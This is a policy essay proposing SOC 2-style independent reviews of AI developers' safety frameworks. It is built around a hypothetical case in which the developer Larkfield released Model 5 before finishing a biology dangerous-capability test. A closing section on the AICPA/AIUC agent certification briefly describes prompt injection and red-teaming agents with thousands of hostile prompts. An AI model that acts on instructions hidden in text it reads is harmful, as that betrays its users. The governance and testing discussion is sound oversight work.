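| Commitment | Framework version 2.1, in force from January 1: "Before we release a model, we will finish all four dangerous-capability tests." |
| What happened | Larkfield released Model 5 on January 20 and finished its biology test on February 10, 21 days later. About 400,000 people used the model in that time. |
| Cause | The release checklist showed the test as complete when only the first of its two stages had ended. |
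| Who found it | A Larkfield biologist, on January 27. Larkfield told us on January 29 and kept the model available while it finished the test. |
| Effect on risk | For 21 days, Larkfield did not know whether Model 5 could help someone build a biological weapon. It runs biology filters only on models that reach the danger threshold, so Model 5 had none. The finished test put the model below the threshold. Larkfield searched all conversations from the 21 days and flagged 212. We read all 212 and found no serious attempt to get such help. |
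| Larkfield's reply | "The early results looked reassuring, so we left the model up. We should have withdrawn it. Since March 2, our release system has blocked any model with an unfinished test." |
| Status | On March 9, we tried to release a dummy model with an unfinished test, and the system blocked it. Larkfield finished every test on time for its five later releases. |
| Reviewer's conclusion | Larkfield did not meet this commitment for Model 5. No other control would have limited the harm if the model had been dangerous, and the reassuring result came too late to count as one. We therefore qualify our opinion on this commitment. |

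The entry separates the effect on risk from the conclusion because Larkfield was lucky that the model turned out to be below the threshold. Its staff would have released the model on January 20 regardless of what the biology test would find. A reader who saw only "the model was below the threshold" might think Larkfield had kept its promise in substance, but the promise was meant to ensure that Larkfield knew the test result before the public had the model.

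The row on who found the problem also matters, because a typical SOC 2 entry would include neither who found it nor how long managers knew about it. Larkfield's own biologist caught it within a week, which is a good sign about the staff. But managers then left the model available for 14 days while knowing it was untested, which is a worse sign than the checklist error.

### Every release or a sample

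With six releases a year, the reviewer should check all of them. A reviewer who picked two of Larkfield's releases at random would miss the late test two times in three, and checking the dates of 24 tests against the logs is not much work.

Sampling still makes sense for controls that operate constantly, such as filters that check every conversation, but the reviewer should sample from each platform where people use the models. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its filters affected only the platforms its contractors used, so a reviewer who sampled ordinary customers' conversations would have missed it.

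The reviewer also needs a complete list of releases, as Marlow's auditor needed a complete list of leavers. A list from Larkfield's press office would leave out models that only its own staff or a few partner companies used. Server records of which models people used would be a better source. The framework has to define "release" clearly, or the developer and its critics will argue about whether partner access counts, as Anthropic and its critics did over Mythos.

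### How long readers would wait

CBIZ found that the SOC reports in its study came out an average of 69.9 days after the end of the period they covered, and that 15% took more than 100 days. One report in the previous year's study took 535 days.

If Larkfield's reviewer matched the average, the annual report would appear on March 11 of the following year, 415 days (almost 14 months) after Larkfield released Model 5. A breach on the first day of the year would take slightly over 14 months to reach readers. Shorter reporting periods would reduce the delay, but the reviewer would have to do the work more often.

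| Reporting rule | Date readers learn of the January 20 release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve-month period | March 11 of the next year | 415 days |
| Six-month period | September 8 | 231 days |
| Three-month period | June 9 | 140 days |
| Notice within 30 days of discovery | February 26 | 37 days |

The table assumes 70 days of work after each period. A reviewer might need less time for a three-month period, but might also be slower than a SOC 2 auditor at first, since nobody has much practice at this.

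A long delay in reporting does more harm in AI than in payroll hosting. Marlow's customers are probably still using the same application when the report arrives, so an old exception still concerns a system that holds their data. By March 11, Larkfield has released five more models and updates, and Model 5 may no longer be in use. Readers can still learn about Larkfield's habits from the entry, but it comes too late for anyone who would have waited for the test before using the model.

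Homewood and colleagues compare reviews on a fixed schedule with reviews triggered by an event, such as a planned release or a serious incident. A fixed schedule assures outsiders that the reviews will continue, and it stops the company from picking a flattering moment. But staff may behave better only around the review date. If a release triggers the review, that habit becomes useful, because staff are most careful around the release, when care matters most. Companies would resist this because the review might delay the release.

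One sensible approach is for the reviewer to report annually and for the developer to issue a short notice within 30 days of discovering a departure. In the annual report, the reviewer could correct any mistakes in the notices and add any departures the developer missed.

### Who reads the findings

Homewood and colleagues list options ranging from publishing nothing, to stating that a review took place, to publishing a summary, to publishing a detailed report with the planned fixes. They also consider giving different readers different amounts of detail. Even under the most thorough approach they suggest, the public gets only a summary, while business customers, industry bodies and government agencies get fuller results in confidence.

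There are good arguments for restricting who can read the report. Staff may speak more openly to a reviewer if their words will stay private, and published details can expose security weaknesses or trade secrets. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members inspect one another's power plants, keeps its reviews confidential, although a plant can say that one took place.

Under SOC 2, outsiders see the vendor's advertising but not the exceptions, and the public could be left in the same position in such a system. A prospective customer can at least demand the report before signing, but someone who might die in an epidemic has no contract with Larkfield and cannot demand anything. A nuclear plant also differs in that it answers to a government inspector, whatever its peers keep private.

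Developers could publish every departure in full and restrict access to the evidence behind it. Larkfield's entry is about 250 words long and would not help anybody build a weapon or break into the company's systems. If Larkfield insisted on removing something, the reviewer could state what kind of information it was and whether the removal was justified, as METR may do at Anthropic.

### Who writes them, and what they must explain

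The developer should write the 30-day notice because it knows its own systems and can write quickly. The reviewer should write everything in the annual report except the reply. If Larkfield's managers had written the "effect on risk" row, they would probably have started with the reassuring test result and might never have mentioned the 14 days in which they left the model available.

The reviewer may also be too lenient. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors want to keep large clients, and that a small firm may depend on one client for much of its income. A firm that also sells the developer consulting or model testing has another reason to please it. Homewood and colleagues suggest choosing a reviewer that sells the developer nothing else.

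That advice is hard to follow because few firms have all the skills. The paper rates the four largest accounting firms as strong on compliance work but weak on AI. Organizations that evaluate models, such as METR, are strong on AI but weak on compliance work. The paper favors pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation organization for developers that can afford it, but acknowledges that sharing the work can make it unclear who is responsible for the result. One firm should therefore sign the opinion and take responsibility for all of it.

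The reviewer should also have to explain a clean opinion, which SOC 2 auditors need not do. Suppose Larkfield had run its biology filters on Model 5 from January 20. The reviewer might then have written, "We did not qualify our opinion because filters blocked biology requests from every user throughout the 21 days. We sent 500 such requests through a copy of the system, and it blocked 497." A reader could judge whether three failures in 500 were acceptable. The explanation would take only two sentences, and a reviewer who could not write them would have reason to reconsider the opinion.

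### Putting old findings on the first page

A customer of the hosting company ANS had to compare two annual reports to discover that a promised fix had failed. Larkfield's reviewer could spare readers that comparison by opening each report with earlier years' departures, the fix Larkfield promised for each, and the result of testing it.

One year without a failure would be weak evidence that Larkfield had fixed the problem. If nothing had changed and each release still had a one-in-six chance of going out with an unfinished test, Larkfield would get through a year of six releases without a failure about a third of the time, and through two years of 12 releases about one time in nine. This is why the reviewer in the example tried to release a dummy model. If Larkfield's system blocks the dummy, that is better evidence than several releases that staff happened to handle correctly.

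A fair rule would let the reviewer drop a departure from the first page once the fix had passed a direct test and then worked for a full period. Developers might otherwise object that an old failure would stay on the first page for years. Larkfield's fix passed its test in March of the first year, so the entry would appear on the first page of the second year's report, and the reviewer could drop it from the first page of the third year's report if nothing else went wrong.

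### Whether a finding should delay a release

Homewood and colleagues describe three policies. A developer could carry on despite the findings, delay certain actions until it complied in a few key areas, or delay them until it complied in every area. They think the first might suit a company's first review, but admit that it gives the company little incentive to fix anything. Delaying for every finding gives the strongest incentive, but staff may resent the reviews, and the company may rush out poor fixes to end the delay.

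The middle policy seems best, but as the paper describes it, the company could choose which findings it agrees with and delay only for those. Larkfield's managers, who thought the early results looked reassuring, might have decided on January 27 that they disagreed. A developer should therefore name the key areas before the review begins and let the reviewer decide whether the developer has complied.

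Larkfield's rule could be to release no new model until the reviewer has confirmed that the release system blocks models with unfinished tests. Larkfield made the fix on March 2 and the reviewer tested it a week later, so the rule would have caused very little delay. A late signature on a staff training record should not delay a release.

The annual report comes out after the releases it covers, so somebody has to check the key controls just before each release, when a failure can still be fixed.

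### Objections to borrowing from SOC 2

Developers write their own commitments and can loosen them. If Larkfield had replaced "before we release a model" with "within 30 days of releasing a model" in June, Model 5's 21-day delay would comply with the new wording, and the same conduct in August would produce no entry. The reviewer can expose such a change by printing both versions and reporting the result under each. Preventing it is harder, because AI safety has no list of outcomes that every framework must achieve, whereas the AICPA's criteria limit how lax a vendor's controls can be in SOC 2. Until such a list exists, a compliance review needs to be accompanied by a review of whether the commitments themselves are adequate.

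A single failure may also be irreversible. If a former employee of Marlow reads some salaries, the harm is real but limited. If Larkfield published the weights of a dangerous model on the internet, people could copy them and nobody could take them back. Having finished 23 of 24 tests would not reduce that harm. This objection is decisive against any report that treats departures mainly as a rate. It is weaker against a report like the one above, which discloses the near miss with Model 5, because publishing near misses gives a company the chance to repair its release process before a model turns out to be dangerous. But the company still needs checks before release, which the report can't replace.

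The developer may be punished for candor. A newspaper might put Larkfield's late test in a headline and ignore a rival that hired no reviewer and published nothing. Homewood and colleagues add that if a review shows a company knew about a danger and did not respond properly, the finding could help prove negligence in court. Larkfield's 14 days would be that kind of evidence. Employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on a successful release. The paper suggests anonymous surveys, private interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

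The suggestion to pay bonuses for compliance seems risky, because the biologist would have a reason not to mention a departure that could lose the team its bonus. Rewarding people for reporting problems would be safer. Publicity would be less one-sided if all the large developers had to publish in the same format at the same time, since Larkfield's single entry would then appear beside everyone else's. Lawmakers could also reduce penalties for departures that a developer reports promptly, though they should not excuse managers for what they do after learning of a departure.

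Publishing the details of an exception may help attackers. If a report says that a filter has stopped working, people could misuse the system before the filter is repaired, so the developer should fix it before describing the failure. In the meantime, the reviewer could note that it has held back one entry and give the date by which it will publish that entry. Larkfield's late test did not need to be held back, and most missed deadlines would not either.

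The reviewer's access is probably the greater security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is a small number, but the theft of a leading model's weights would be unusually serious. The paper recommends familiar precautions, such as logging every file the reviewer opens and restricting the most sensitive documents to a supervised room. Checking Larkfield's entry would have required test logs and a set of conversations, but not the model's weights.

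### Who could act on an exception

SOC 2 exceptions matter because Ashby can respond to them by keeping its payroll data away from Marlow. Larkfield's departure from its framework endangers people who may never have heard of the company. A business that uses Model 5 to answer customer emails has little reason of its own to care about the biology test, since the model answers emails equally well either way. Even if every business customer read the entry, most could sensibly renew. This problem is separate from customers skimming the report, and a clearer report would not solve it.

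Some readers have power over a developer. Its directors can hold back the next release if the reviewer reports to them directly rather than through the managers who approved the last one. Regulators can act if the law makes the framework binding, as California's does, but they would need to receive the entry recording the departure. The simplest change would be to require developers to report every departure to the regulator by the same deadline as the public notice.

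Employees can refuse to approve a release or take their concerns to the board. Homewood and colleagues suggest giving them a lightly redacted report under a confidentiality agreement. Larkfield's staff would learn from it that managers had overridden a commitment for two weeks, which most of them could not otherwise find out.

Competitors are also likely to read the reports closely. The paper points out that some developers, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have already released. Evidence that a rival is following its framework could reduce the pressure to cut corners. News that Larkfield had skipped a test could increase that pressure if other developers took it as permission to skip tests too. They would be less likely to take it that way if Larkfield faced a visible consequence.

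Insurers might be able to respond to repeated departures by charging the developer more. But an ordinary policy limits what it pays, and the worst outcomes would exceed any limit, so the premium would understate the danger. Regulators and directors seem best placed to respond. Each entry in the report could end with the names of those who received it, the date, and what they decided. If the row for the regulator's decision stayed blank for a year, journalists and legislators could ask why.

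### The AICPA's new certification for AI agents

The AICPA has entered AI assurance, though with a different purpose. On October 19, 2026, it announced a certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. The certification combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, and The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as one joint offering.

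AIUC launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025 as a kind of SOC 2 for AI agents. It has more than 50 controls, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, and covers risks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The auditor examines the agent's code, settings and logs. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits against the standard, reports that AIUC then attacks the agent with thousands of hostile prompts before it issues a certificate. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter, according to Schellman (2026), the first firm authorized as an auditor.

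The certification does not appear to cover safety frameworks. Sensiba says that AIUC-1 evaluates individual agents and agent systems, while other standards examine how a whole organization governs its AI. For example, KPMG (2026) obtained a certificate for one of its products, the agent platform aIQ Capture, after more than 900 technical tests. Larkfield could get a certificate for a customer service agent built on Model 5 before finishing its biology test. One of the standard's six areas, societal impact, may overlap with the subjects of a safety framework, but testing how an agent responds to prompts can't establish whether its developer kept a promise about release dates.

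A framework review could copy two features of this arrangement. Quarterly tests would reveal problems sooner. An accounting firm could gather evidence and a specialist could attack the system, a division of work close to the pairing that Homewood and colleagues favor.

AIUC's many roles are a reason for caution. It wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance. If it insures the agents it certifies, it has a financial reason to be strict, because it pays when they fail. It also has a reason to keep certificates attainable, because certifying more companies brings in more business. A buyer would still want a list of the tests the agent failed and what happened next, as Marlow's customers get.
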